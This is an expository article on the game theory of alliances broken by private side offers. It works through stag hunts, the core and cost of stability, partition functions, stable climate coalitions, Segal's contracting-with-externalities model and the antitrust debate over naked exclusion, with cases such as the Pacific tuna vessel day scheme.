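# How private offers to some members break up alliances

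## What the problem is and the terms needed to state it

An alliance is a group whose members each gain if enough of them keep to a joint course of action. Examples are firms that jointly hold a price and states that agree to limit their fishing. An alliance can be stable while its members consider only each other's actions, yet break up once someone offers one of them a separate deal. The subject belongs to game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to the economics of contracts.

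One example is the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, eight Pacific island states whose waters supply about 80% of the skipjack tuna caught in the western and central Pacific. Since 2012 they have run a vessel day scheme, in which each state gets an allowance of fishing days and sells them to foreign fleets at or above a common benchmark price, around US$6,000 a day in 2014. The scheme keeps days scarce, which raises their price and protects the fish. *Stabilising cooperation through pragmatic tolerance* (Yeeting, Weikard and colleagues, 2017) describes a separate deal between Kiribati, one of the members, and the European Union. Kiribati exempted the EU's tuna boats, most of them Spanish, from the scheme and charged them US$2,207 a day, and the EU gave it US$8 million in aid in return. Under pressure from the other members, Kiribati began to apply the scheme to the Spanish boats in 2015. The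 EU did not accept those terms, the fisheries agreement was suspended, and the boats left.

The alliance survived the episode. In the Council of the European Union's text, a later EU–Kiribati protocol takes part of its definition of a fishing day from Kiribati's vessel day regulations. Ministers of the Parties to the Nauru Agreement have also praised Vanuatu for applying the longline version of the scheme in 2025.

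This case illustrates most of the terms. Kiribati is a faction, meaning one member, or a subgroup of members, of the alliance. The EU is the offerer, the party that proposes a separate deal to a faction (an offerer can also be a member of the alliance). The aid is a side payment, a transfer of money or other value that rewards someone for an action. The deal also had an externality, an effect on the payoffs of members outside the deal. Cheap fishing days in Kiribati's waters undercut the price the other seven were trying to hold, and the extra fishing thinned a stock that migrates between their zones. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, writes the payoff of member i as uᵢ(x) − tᵢ, where x lists every member's dealings with the offerer and tᵢ is what member i pays (a negative number if the money flows the other way). The externality enters through x, because member i's payoff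 depends on the whole list and not just on i's own entry.

Private and secret offers are different, though economists often use one word for both. An offer is private if it is made to one faction separately, whether or not the others can see it. It is secret if the others cannot see its terms. Kiribati's deal was private, but the other members knew enough about it to object. When Segal writes of "privately observed" offers, he means secret ones.

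### Two members and one offer

The simplest version has two members, A and B. If both hold to the joint course, each gets 3. A member who leaves gets 2 whatever the other does, and a member who holds while the other leaves gets 0. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A leaves | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both members holding is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Either member would drop from 3 to 2 by leaving. Both leaving is also an equilibrium, since a member who holds alone gets 0. Which equilibrium occurs depends on how much the members trust each other to hold. If A thinks B will hold with probability p, A expects 3p from holding and a certain 2 from leaving, so A holds only if p is above two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together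 or a hare each alone. As the philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt*, only the stag hunter runs the risk that the other will not cooperate.

Now an offerer promises 1.5 to A alone for leaving. A gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 by leaving and at most 3 by holding, so A leaves. B would then get 0 by holding alone, so B also leaves and gets 2, even though nobody paid B to leave.

Any payment above 1 has the same effect, because it raises A's payoff from leaving above 3. The breakup lowers the two members' combined payoff by 2 (from 6 to 4, before the payment), but the offerer has to cover only A's half of that loss. Somebody who would gain 1.2 from the breakup can therefore pay A 1.1 and still profit, even though the three parties together end up 0.8 worse off.

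Smaller payments also do some harm. If A is offered 0.5, it is still an equilibrium for both to hold, but A must now be more than five sixths sure that B will hold, up from two thirds. If B knows of the offer, B must consider whether A is that sure.

A member's reservation payoff is what it gets by refusing an offer, given what the others do. If B stays, A's reservation payoff is 3. If B has already left, it is only 2, and A can get the same 2 by leaving unpaid, so no payment is needed to make A leave. The payment needed to make a member leave therefore depends on what that member expects the others to do.

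A member whose choice decides whether the alliance holds is pivotal. In a group of two, both members are pivotal. In a larger group, whether a member is pivotal depends on how many members the joint course needs and how many it has. Major changes at the International Whaling Commission, for example, take a 75% majority. When the commission had 40 members, 30 votes carried a change and 11 stopped it if everyone voted. An alliance of exactly 30 could not lose anyone, so every member was pivotal, while no single member of an alliance of 35 was. Small states' votes carried more weight there at that time than they would have in other forums, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. Critics accused Japan of buying these votes with aid. Its alternate commissioner, Masayuki Komatsu, denied it in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002),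 and pointed out that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which did not oppose it.

The two-member example also assumes that the pact between A and B is non-binding and that the offerer's promise to A is binding. An agreement is binding if something outside it, such as a court, will enforce it; a non-binding agreement lasts only while each party prefers to keep it. If a contract held A to the pact, A could not leave for 3.5. If A expected the offerer to renege, A would compare 3 with 2 and stay. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analyse players who promise one another payments before a game begins. They assume that the promises bind, and mention a bond posted with a third party, legal enforcement and reputation as possible ways to make them binding.

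Adding 1.5 to 2 also assumes transferable utility, meaning that value passes from one party to another at a one-to-one rate, so money and the benefits of cooperation can be measured in the same units. Jackson and Wilkie assume this too. The assumption holds only roughly when aid money is weighed against the future of a fish stock.

### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, the original payoffs already give each player an incentive to defect. Jackson and Wilkie give a standard example in which two people can each spend 5 to supply one unit of a good that both will enjoy. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth 3.

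| | Other contributes | Other withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Withhold | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Withholding is better whatever the other does (4 against 2, or 0 against −1), so both withhold and get nothing, even without a third party. A and B were in a different position. Before the offer, neither could gain by leaving a partner who held, so the offer created the temptation to leave.

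After the offer, A's choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since leaving gives A a higher payoff whatever B does, but B's choice does not, because B would still hold if A did. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players end up with less than cooperation would have given them, and both would welcome a rule that forced them to cooperate. Here A ends up with 3.5, more than the earlier 3, and B bears all of the members' loss, so once the offer is made, A has no reason to want it forbidden.

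Real alliances tend to mix the two problems, and the tuna states did. Yeeting and colleagues estimate that in 2014 Papua New Guinea would have earned US$93 million from full compliance with the vessel day scheme. Under the looser practice of the time, it collected 76 million in access fees and 68 million in transfers from outside parties. Bending the rules would have cost it 17 million without the transfers, but with them it gained 51 million, the same pattern as in the two-member example. For Kiribati, the transfers fell just short of making up the loss. It collected 50 million in fees and 16 million in transfers, against 67 million from full compliance. Yet the researchers estimate that Kiribati would have earned 95 million, with no outside money, by quitting the scheme while the others stayed in, which is the older temptation of the prisoner's dilemma.

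These sums are rough because fleet data are confidential and the transfers include dividends and jobs from joint fishing ventures, which are not strictly payments for breaking a rule. The sums also leave out the cost of overfishing. When Yeeting and colleagues subtract that cost, using a discount rate of 5% a year, the eight states together are US$49 million better off under full compliance, though Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands still gain from bending the rules. The researchers conclude that tolerating some side deals may keep members who would otherwise leave, so a private offer that one member accepts does not always end an alliance.

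### Where the offer comes from

A subgroup may also leave by its own agreement, without an outsider. For example, two of three partners can sometimes earn more as a pair than their combined share in the full group. Leaving in this way is called blocking, and the core is the set of arrangements that no subgroup can profitably block. A and B cannot profit by blocking, since leaving alone gives each 2 instead of 3, and leaving together gives them a total of 4 instead of 6.

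An outsider can also buy members, as the EU did with Kiribati. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) looks at third parties who would be harmed by others' cooperation and who respond by bribing them, penalizing them or sabotaging their channels of communication. *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (Spier and Che, 2008) models one defendant who faces several plaintiffs when going to court has fixed costs. The defendant makes divide-and-conquer offers, which are unequal offers that pay some members well so that the rest give in for little or nothing. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the problem gets worse as the number of plaintiffs grows.

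In the remaining and least obvious case, one member pays another to act differently. Jackson and Wilkie show that this can destroy an arrangement that was both stable and the best available to the group. In their example, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
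| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Up and Left is an equilibrium and gives the pair 4 in total, more than any other cell. But the row player could make binding promises to pay the column player for choosing Centre: slightly more than 2 if the row is Up, slightly more than 3 if it is Down, and a tiny amount if it is Middle. Centre is then the column player's best choice against every row. The row player picks Middle, pays the tiny amount and keeps almost 3, without ever owing the two larger payments. The column player could do the same in reverse. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with two players, an equilibrium survives when such promises are possible only if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure by being the only one to make them. This equilibrium does not survive, because it gives each player 2 and each could secure 3.

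A and B pass this test. Both already get 3 by holding to the alliance, which is the highest payoff in their table, so a member who paid the other to break it would end up with less. No subgroup gains by leaving and no member gains by buying the other, but an outsider can break the alliance by spending a little more than 1.

### Who gains when an alliance breaks

An alliance that fits these definitions may or may not be worth saving. Yeeting and colleagues call the tuna states' price agreement "cartel-like". It brings money to small island economies and limits fishing, and foreign fleets pay for it. When a price cartel loses a member to a separate deal, customers gain at the firms' expense. In Spier and Che's model, the defendant's offers leave the plaintiffs with less and weaken the defendant's own incentives, but more cases settle and less money is spent on litigation. Posner and colleagues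 likewise say divide-and-conquer tactics can raise or reduce social welfare, depending on conditions.

Segal calls an outcome inefficient when the offerer and the members could have done better in total. He notes that efficiency in this sense carries no moral weight when the contracts also affect other people, such as the final consumers of a product. In the two-member example, the three parties together lose 0.8, but a large enough benefit to everyone else would outweigh that loss.

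## When part of a group can do better on its own

Blocking and the core come from cooperative game theory, the study of which agreements people will reach if any set of them can make a binding agreement. A and B in the two-member example could not make one.

The basic tool of cooperative game theory is the characteristic function, which gives the total payoff v(S) that the members of each subgroup S can secure by acting together. If A and B can secure 2 each on their own and 6 together, then v(A) = 2, v(B) = 2 and v(A, B) = 6.

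Write N for the whole group and xᵢ for the payoff of member i. A division shares out exactly what the whole group earns, so the payoffs add up to v(N). A subgroup S blocks a division if its members get less in total than they could earn on their own:

Σ xᵢ (over the members of S) < v(S)

When this holds, the members of S can leave and share the difference so that each of them gains. The core contains the divisions that no subgroup blocks, which means that

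Σ xᵢ (over all members) = v(N), and Σ xᵢ (over the members of S) ≥ v(S) for every subgroup S.

For A and B, the core contains every division of the 6 that gives each of them at least 2. A can therefore get anything from 2 to 4, with B getting the rest, and an equal split of 3 each is in the middle of that range.

### A prize that any two of three can take

Some groups have no stable division at all. Suppose that any two of three members can take a prize of 10, as when a majority decides how to spend a budget. One member alone gets nothing, and all three together still get 10. A division in the core would have to satisfy

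x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 10 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 10.

Each member's payoff appears twice in these inequalities, so adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 30. The three payoffs would have to total at least 15, but there is only 10 to share, so the core is empty.

In practice the members would go round in circles. If members 1 and 2 take 5 each, member 3 can offer member 2 a better deal, with 6 for member 2 and 4 for member 3. Member 1 now has nothing and can offer member 3 an even split, which beats 4. An equal three-way division fails too, because any two members would hold 6⅔ between them when they could take 10. (The same circling can occur when people pair off to share rooms, which mathematicians call the roommates problem.)

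The group of three loses nothing in total by staying together, because a pair earns 10 and the member left out earns 0, while all three together also earn 10. Games in which separate subgroups never lose by merging are called superadditive. Ray (2007) points out in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* that superadditivity does not guarantee a stable division.

Suppose members can divide their time among subgroups, each subgroup earns in proportion to the time all its members spend working together, and nobody works more than full time. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley showed that the core is non-empty exactly when the members cannot earn more in total this way than by all working together full time. In the majority game, each of the three pairs can work together half the time, so every member works full time. Each pair earns 5, for a total of 15. This is more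 than the 10 the whole group earns together, so the core is empty.

A stable division does exist if one member is indispensable. Suppose members 2 and 3 could not take the prize without member 1. The core would then contain a single division, with 10 for member 1 and nothing for the others. If member 2 held out for a share of 1, members 1 and 3 could leave and divide that 1 between them. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) states that, in games where each subgroup either wins a fixed prize or gets nothing, the core is empty unless some member belongs to every winning subgroup. Such members then share the whole prize, and any others get nothing.

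### What it costs to keep everyone in

Bachrach and colleagues consider an outsider who wants the group to stay together and offers it a lump sum on condition that nobody leaves. They define the cost of stability as the smallest sum that makes the core non-empty.

In the majority game the cost of stability is 5. The three members then have 15 to share, and (5, 5, 5) gives every pair the 10 it could take by leaving. No other division of the 15 would work, since each pair must get exactly 10. The best timetable also earned 15, because the best timetable always earns exactly the total the group needs to be stable. The cost of stability is therefore the gap between that total and what the group already earns.

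When n members have equal votes and q votes win the prize, the cost of stability is n/q − 1 times the prize. A few cases show how much the voting rule matters:

| Members | Votes needed | Subsidy needed, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 101 | 51 | 98% |
| 99 | 66 | 50% |
| 101 | 101 | 0% |

In a large group that decides by bare majority, the subsidy has to be nearly as big as the prize. No subsidy is needed under a unanimity rule, because no subgroup can win anything by leaving.

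The subsidy may have to be larger when it matters who is in a subgroup and not only how many. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with n members, the subsidy can be as high as roughly √n − 1 times what the group earns, or about nine times for 100 members. If only the size of a subgroup matters, their argument shows that doubling the group's earnings is always enough.

With the minimum subsidy, the members receive (5, 5, 5), and every pair is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. Suppose an offerer promises to add 1 to what members 1 and 2 would earn by leaving as a pair. That pair must now get 11 to stay, and the group's total has to rise to 15.5 to keep everyone in. The third party must provide the additional 0.5, while the offerer pays nothing if the pair stays.

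### Would the leavers stay together?

A subgroup that threatens to leave might itself break up later, in which case its threat doesn't seem credible. Perhaps the definition of the core counts too many threats as credible.

Ray shows that, for binding agreements without externalities, the core stays the same even if we ignore threats from subgroups that would themselves break up. Suppose that a subgroup T blocks a division, but some of its members, W, would then leave T because they could do better still. The members of W gained by joining T and would gain again by leaving it, so they could have blocked the original division themselves.

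This argument lets the leavers divide their takings however they like. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, assume instead that every group, including a breakaway one, follows the Nash bargaining solution. This is the division that maximises the product of the members' gains over what each would get without an agreement. They restrict it to divisions that no subgroup can block with a division of the same kind. They prove that with transferable utility, if the whole group earns at least as much as its parts, some stable division then exists that wastes nothing, even in games with an empty core. (The proof needs a mild condition on the members' bargaining weights.)

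In the majority game, a breakaway pair would split the prize evenly under this rule. The division (5, 5, 0) is then stable, though hardly fair, because member 3 can offer either of the others only 5, which they already have.

The assumption of a fixed way to divide matters a great deal for the study of private offers, though. Member 3 has nothing and would gladly give 6 to member 2 and keep 4. Only the rule about how pairs divide prevents that offer, and someone who wants to break up a group has good reason to ignore the rule.

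When agreements are not binding, game theorists use other tests. Robert Aumann's strong equilibrium is a set of choices from which no subgroup of any size can move so that all its members gain, while everyone else's choices stay fixed. The test assumes that any subgroup can meet, agree on a move and carry it out, which is often unrealistic. In the contribution game from Jackson and Wilkie, the only equilibrium is for both players to withhold. This is not a strong equilibrium, because both would gain by contributing together, so the game has no strong equilibrium. Yet the joint move to contributing would not last, since each player would then do better by withholding.

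Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston addressed this problem in 1987 with the coalition-proof equilibrium. They count a joint move only if no smaller group of the movers would want to make a further move, and they judge that further move by the same standard, down to single players. One can picture all the players discussing their plans in a room. They leave one at a time with their choices fixed, and only those still inside can change their plans. The outcome where both withhold passes this test. The alliance of A and B also passes when both hold, and it is a strong equilibrium too. The outcome where both leave fails, because A and B could agree to hold instead, and neither would then want to leave.

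The weakness of coalition-proofness is that only members of the group that deviated first can deviate again. A deviator cannot team up with someone who was left out, yet this is how the majority game keeps cycling, as when member 1, who was left out, lures member 3 away from a deal with member 2.

Farsighted stability takes into account the moves that may follow an offer. The idea goes back to a criticism that John Harsanyi made in 1974, and Michael Chwe developed it twenty years later. Each subgroup in a chain of moves compares its present position with its position at the end of the chain and ignores the steps in between. Suppose member 2 has 5 and gets an offer of 6 from member 3. If member 1 would then tempt member 3 away with 5, member 2 would end up with nothing, so a farsighted member 2 might well turn down the 6.

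It is hard to know where the chain ends, because several chains may start from the same move and people can disagree about which one will follow. In Ray's example, two players without an agreement could end up at either of two equilibria, with payoffs of (5, 1) or (1, 5). If each player expects the equilibrium that gives them 5, each will reject any agreement worth less than that to them. If cooperation cannot give both of them 5, no agreement survives, even though one of the players must be wrong about which equilibrium would follow.

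### When the value of leaving depends on the others

So far v(S) has been a fixed number, but with externalities, what a subgroup earns after leaving depends on what everyone else does next. Game theorists then replace the characteristic function with a partition function, which gives each subgroup's payoff for every way the other players might group themselves.

*Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) gives an example with three players, who earn 3 each if they all stay separate. If any two merge, the pair earns 7, a gain of 1, and the third player earns 0, a loss of 3. All three together earn 8. Each successive merger raises the combined earnings of the players who merge, but the total for all three is highest, at 9, when nobody merges.

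A member deciding whether to leave a group has to guess how the others will respond. Ray illustrates the possible guesses with three identical firms, each of which chooses how much to sell. With profits scaled to give round numbers, a cartel of all three earns 36, or 12 per firm. If two firms act as one and the third sells independently, the pair earns 16 in total and the third firm earns 16. If all three sell independently, each earns 9.

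John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the field, assumed that outsiders will do whatever hurts a breakaway group most. The two remaining firms could flood the market and push the price down to cost, so a firm that left the cartel would expect no profit. On this assumption, a member should accept any payment, however small. Ray calls this absurd, since flooding the market would also wipe out the profits of the firms that did it. He suggests that the assumption is left over from zero-sum games, in which hurting the other side is the same as helping yourself. Those games fill more than 400 of the 740 pages of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

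Ray also rejects the defence that pessimism is at least the cautious choice. If pessimism makes a subgroup too timid to object to others' plans, those plans become easier to carry out.

Under the optimistic assumption, the others do whatever suits the leaver best. Here, the two remaining firms would stay together, and the leaver would earn 16 instead of 12. But those two would have little reason to stay together, because they would get only 8 each, and either could get 9 by leaving.

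The equilibrium assumption is that the others will do what is best for themselves. Here the remaining pair would split up, and the leaver would earn 9 instead of the 12 it would earn by staying in the cartel. The cartel survives because it would collapse completely if any one member left.

Ray also constructs a three-player game that works the other way. If all three cooperate, they can get 3.3 each. A player who leaves gets 3.7, and the other two get 2.7 each. Those two would get only 2.6 each if they also split up, so they stay together, and the third gains by leaving. The total falls from 9.9 to 9.1. No other agreement among the three would prevent this, because none gives every player 3.7. The result also holds under small changes in the payoffs. So an alliance is easier to leave when the remaining members would stay together.

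The equilibrium assumption seems the most reasonable of the three, but it needs a theory of how the remaining players will regroup, and that can depend on details of the bargaining. Montero studies a procedure in which chance decides who makes each proposal. She compares it with one in which whoever rejects a proposal makes the next, and finds that neither is more efficient in general. She also shows that if the whole group forms at once, the members' expected payoffs must lie in the core of a game where v(S) is what S would get in equilibrium.

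### A treaty among five countries

Economists who study cartels and climate treaties often use a simpler test, which Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues applied to price cartels in 1983. An alliance is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while the other members stay. It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

A model of pollution control in Ray shows how the test works. Each of five countries gets a payoff equal to the total effort of all five minus half the square of its own effort. For each extra unit of effort, a country acting alone gains 1 and loses an amount equal to its current effort, so it chooses an effort of 1. In an alliance of k countries, an extra unit benefits the members by k in total, so each member chooses k.

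The k members contribute k² between them and the outsiders contribute 5 − k. This gives

- each member: k² + (5 − k) − k²/2
- each outsider: k² + (5 − k) − 1/2

| Members (k) | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no alliance) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | none | 62.5 |

The best result by far is for all five to cooperate, but a member of that alliance gets 12.5 and could get 16.5 by leaving the other four to carry on. An alliance of four fails as well, since a member gets 9 and could get 10.5 outside. In an alliance of three, a member gets 6.5 either way. No outsider wants to be the fourth member, because that would mean getting 9 instead of 10.5. Three is therefore the largest stable alliance. (An alliance of two also passes, with outsiders indifferent about joining.)

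Even with a hundred countries, no alliance of more than three would be stable. The advantage of staying in an alliance of k countries over leaving it is ½(k − 1)(3 − k), which is negative when k is greater than three and does not depend on the total number of countries.

Members of the alliance of three are also exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, so any positive offer will break the alliance. When one member leaves, total welfare falls from 40.5 to 29.5. The leaver loses nothing and keeps the payment. The two remaining members lose 1.5 each, and the two countries that were never in the alliance lose 4 each. A token payment therefore causes a loss of 11, whereas in the two-member example an offerer had to pay a little more than 1 to cause a loss of 2.

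The damage stops there because the last two members get 5 each by staying together and 4.5 by parting, so an offerer would have to pay more than 0.5 to get one of them to leave. The original outsiders stand to lose the most, so they have good reason to pay the members to stay. But they would have to protect all three members from such offers, while the offerer needs to win over only one.

All of this assumes that the remaining members stay together when one leaves. Ray lets them respond and reaches the opposite conclusion, that all five countries cooperate. If one country left for good, the other four would not hold together, because one of them could get 10.5 instead of 9 by leaving too. The last three would stay together. The first country to leave would then get 10.5, not the 16.5 it might have hoped for. This is less than the 12.5 it gets by staying, so it doesn't leave. The same reasoning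 gives full cooperation among eight, thirteen or twenty countries, but not among four, six or seven.

This happier result rests on the tie in the alliance of three, which Ray breaks in favour of staying. An offerer could break it the other way. Suppose the offerer promises a small sum to any country that leaves an alliance of three:

1. An alliance of three would now lose a member and become a pair.
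2. A country thinking of leaving an alliance of four would foresee this. It would expect to end up with 6.5 and not 10.5, so it would stay and get 9.
3. The alliance of four is now stable, so the first country can leave the full alliance and get 16.5.

Full cooperation breaks down, and the total drops from 62.5 to 52.5. The offerer pays nothing, because no alliance of three forms. The two larger promises in Jackson and Wilkie's game also achieve their effect without having to be paid.

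Both versions of the five-country story also assume that a country that leaves cannot easily return. Ray notes that this fits some cases, such as a country that has built dirty factories and would have to tear them down to rejoin. If leaving is reversible, the remaining members can pay the leaver to come back. They might even disband, hoping to force the leaver to return on equal terms.

### Cooperation without contact

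Subgroups can matter even when nobody can make an offer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) examines the idea that agents too far apart in the universe ever to affect one another might still gain by serving each other's goals. If they reason alike, one agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. Following an informal discussion by Gloor in 2018, Treutlein asks whether subgroups would choose to cooperate only among themselves. In one example, three agents get 3 each if they all pursue their own goals. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by serving only each other's goals. A stable compromise does exist at (5, 5, 3), though the third agent gains nothing from it. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists if each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions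 and a subgroup expects those left out to adopt the least favourable compromise they reasonably might. If a subgroup instead expects them simply to pursue their own goals, there may be no stable compromise, and the agents would have to work out which subgroup to cooperate with without communicating.

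## How an outsider breaks an alliance with separate offers

An outsider can pay members to leave an alliance that no subgroup would otherwise leave. The cost depends on whether the outsider approaches the members all at once or one by one, and on what each member expects the others to do.

Suppose three members each get 12 while their alliance holds. An offerer proposes a separate contract to each member. A member who signs gives up its place in the alliance and keeps only the payment. The alliance survives one signature but fails if two members sign, and a member who has not signed then gets nothing. The offerer gains G if the alliance fails. The members lose a total of 36, so the four parties together gain only if G is more than 36.

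### Offers made all at once

Suppose the offerer announces all its offers publicly and at once, and the members then decide simultaneously. Suppose also, for now, that the members coordinate as well as they can without a binding agreement, which means they refuse whenever refusing together is an equilibrium.

If no offer exceeds 12, all three members refuse. An offer of 13 wins over member 1, because it is more than the alliance ever pays. Members 2 and 3 still get 12 each if they both refuse, so the offerer must also pay one of them more than 12. Breaking the alliance therefore costs slightly more than 24, and the offerer does it if G is larger than that. (From here on, a price of 12 or 24 means slightly more than that figure.) The two members who sign lose nothing, while the third loses 12 and is paid nothing. An offerer who had to give all three the same terms would pay 36, which is the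 full harm.

If the members don't coordinate, the offerer can propose a tiny payment to each of the three. If member 1 expects the other two to sign, it expects the alliance to fail whatever it does, so it prefers the tiny payment to nothing. The same reasoning applies to members 2 and 3. All three signing is therefore an equilibrium, in which the offerer breaks up the alliance for almost nothing.

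This only works because the offerer approaches one more member than it needs. If it made tiny offers to members 1 and 2 alone, either of them could save the alliance by refusing, and would. When a third member also gets an offer, no member can save the alliance by refusing alone.

An offer of 1 tempts a member only if that member sees more than an 11 in 12 chance that both others will sign. With an offer of 6, an even chance is enough. An offerer who relies on the members' failure to coordinate therefore depends on their expectations, and a small offer is unlikely to work unless something has already convinced them that the alliance is finished.

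### Why the offerer wants refusal to hurt

Segal's model covers such cases. Member i gets uᵢ(x) − tᵢ, and the offerer gets f(x) + Σ tᵢ. In the three-member example, xᵢ is 1 if member i signs and 0 if not, f(x) is G once two members have signed, and tᵢ is negative because the offerer pays the members.

The offerer commits to a set of publicly seen offers, and each member accepts or refuses. Write x₋ᵢ for what everyone except member i does. Member i accepts if

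uᵢ(x) − tᵢ ≥ uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ).

The right-hand side is the member's reservation payoff when all the others go ahead. The offerer has no reason to leave a member with more than this, so it sets the two sides equal. Solving for tᵢ and adding up gives

offerer's profit = f(x) + Σ uᵢ(x) − Σ uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ).

The first two terms make up the total payoff of everyone involved, and the last is the sum of the reservation payoffs. The offerer can therefore profit in two ways. It can make the whole group richer, or it can make refusal worse. In the example, the terms come to these amounts:

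| Members who sign | Total payoff of all four | Sum of reservation payoffs | Offerer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 36 | −12 |
| 2 | G | 24 | G − 24 |
| 3 | G | 0 | G |

The third signature adds nothing to the total, since the alliance has already failed. But it is worth 24 to the offerer, because a member who refuses gets 12 if only one other member signs and 0 if two others do.

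Segal focuses on the equilibrium the offerer likes best, which is the bottom row. He acknowledges that there may be other equilibria, and says his results keep the same direction if the members settle on the equilibrium they prefer.

If a member who refuses gets the same payoff whatever contracts the others sign, the offerer cannot make refusal worse. Segal proves that the offerer then chooses the outcome with the highest total payoff for itself and the members. Suppose each member of the alliance had a fallback worth 12 regardless of who else signed. The offerer would still pay 24 for two signatures, but the total harm from the breakup would now be only 24, and the offerer would break up the alliance only if doing so was worth more than that to it.

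The offerer signs up too many members if each signature hurts those who refuse, and too few if each signature helps them. Segal's examples of harm include workers who promise an employer not to join a union and voters who sell their votes to someone with a bad policy.

A corporate raider who would run a company better may fail to take it over, because the improvement would raise the value of every share and each shareholder is tempted to keep theirs. A raider who would loot the company would lower the value of any shares it did not buy, so shareholders rush to sell even though they would all rather keep the raider out. In some industries, holding out also protects competition. As a buyer acquires rival firms, prices rise and the remaining owners earn more by refusing to sell, so the buyer may never complete its monopoly.

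These comparisons require that the total payoff depend only on how much trade takes place, not on who trades, and that all trades come in the same increments. Segal gives an example with two unequal members in which the offerer trades too much even though trade helps refusers, because cutting back with one member makes it profitable to expand with the other. His comparison also doesn't cover the sale of a single nuclear weapon to one of several rival states, because it matters a great deal who buys it. The result gives only the direction of any inefficiency, and the outcome may still be efficient in particular cases.

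Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examines what happens when the offerer cannot steer members towards the equilibrium it likes best, or cannot give different members different contracts. In the three-member example, members become more eager to sign as others sign, so losing the ability to steer them raises the offerer's cost from almost nothing to 24.

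In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan derives the best scheme for a cautious offerer in a much larger class of games, including networks and public goods. The offerer ranks the members and offers the first one terms good enough to accept no matter what the others do. The second member can then count on the first accepting, and so on down the list. Payments of 12, 12 and almost nothing fit this pattern.

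### Exclusive contracts and the Chicago objection

Much of this theory grew out of an argument about antitrust law. A monopolist sometimes asks its customers to sign exclusive contracts, promising not to buy from a rival. Courts worried that such contracts could keep rivals out of the market. Robert Bork and other scholars associated with the University of Chicago replied that customers would not give up the benefits of competition unless the monopolist paid them for the loss, and that it couldn't afford to.

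Suppose a monopolist has 100 customers and earns 6 from each if it keeps a rival out, but nothing if the rival enters. Each customer would be 8 better off with the rival in the market. Customers lose more than the monopolist gains because the monopoly price also deters purchases that would have been worth making. Paying all 100 customers for their loss would cost 800, but the monopoly is worth only 600, so on these numbers Bork is right.

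In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) pointed out that the seller may not have to pay every customer, or pay any of them much. In their example, a rival needs 15 of the 100 customers to operate efficiently, so the seller can keep it out by locking up 86. A customer who believes the others will sign expects no rival to come, and so loses nothing by signing. As with the three members, the others' signatures must be enough without that customer's own. At least 86 others must sign for the rival to stay out whatever the customer does.

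If the customers do coordinate, the seller in this example can't profitably exclude the rival, because paying 86 of them in full costs 688, more than the 600 it would gain. In a comment published in 2000, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston reworked the argument and showed that a seller able to make unequal offers need not rely on customers being confused or pessimistic. Suppose the rival needs 40 customers instead of 15. The seller now has to sign only 61, which costs 488. It makes a profit of 112, the 61 signers break even, and the other 39 customers lose 312 in total.

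Bork's sum wrongly assumed that the seller must compensate every customer it harms. The seller has to compensate only enough customers to keep the rival out, and it collects the monopoly price from every customer. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) tested a version of the game in a laboratory and found that the possibility of unequal offers also changed what happened when customers could talk to each other.

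Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley replied in a 1998 paper with the same main title, *Naked Exclusion*. They thanked Segal and Whinston for improving the analysis and conceded a good deal to Bork, agreeing that the price of exclusive contracts normally makes it unprofitable to exclude a rival this way. The strategy can work when a rival must reach some minimum size to survive, and when the customers expect it to work and cannot organise against it.

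They then checked the theory against the Supreme Court decisions that shaped American law on exclusive dealing, and found that it did not fit them. In *Jefferson Parish*, a New Orleans hospital got all its anaesthesiology from one group of doctors, but the area had at least 20 hospitals, so an excluded anaesthesiologist could work at many others. In *Standard Stations*, an oil company that required its petrol stations to sell its own fuel had more than 75 competitors and sold less than a quarter of the petrol in the western United States. In *Tampa Electric*, the coal supplier's exclusive contract covered 1% of its regional market.

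A large market share also would not prove by itself that a seller has excluded its rivals. If a rival needs only 10% of the market to survive, a seller with 70% has not excluded it.

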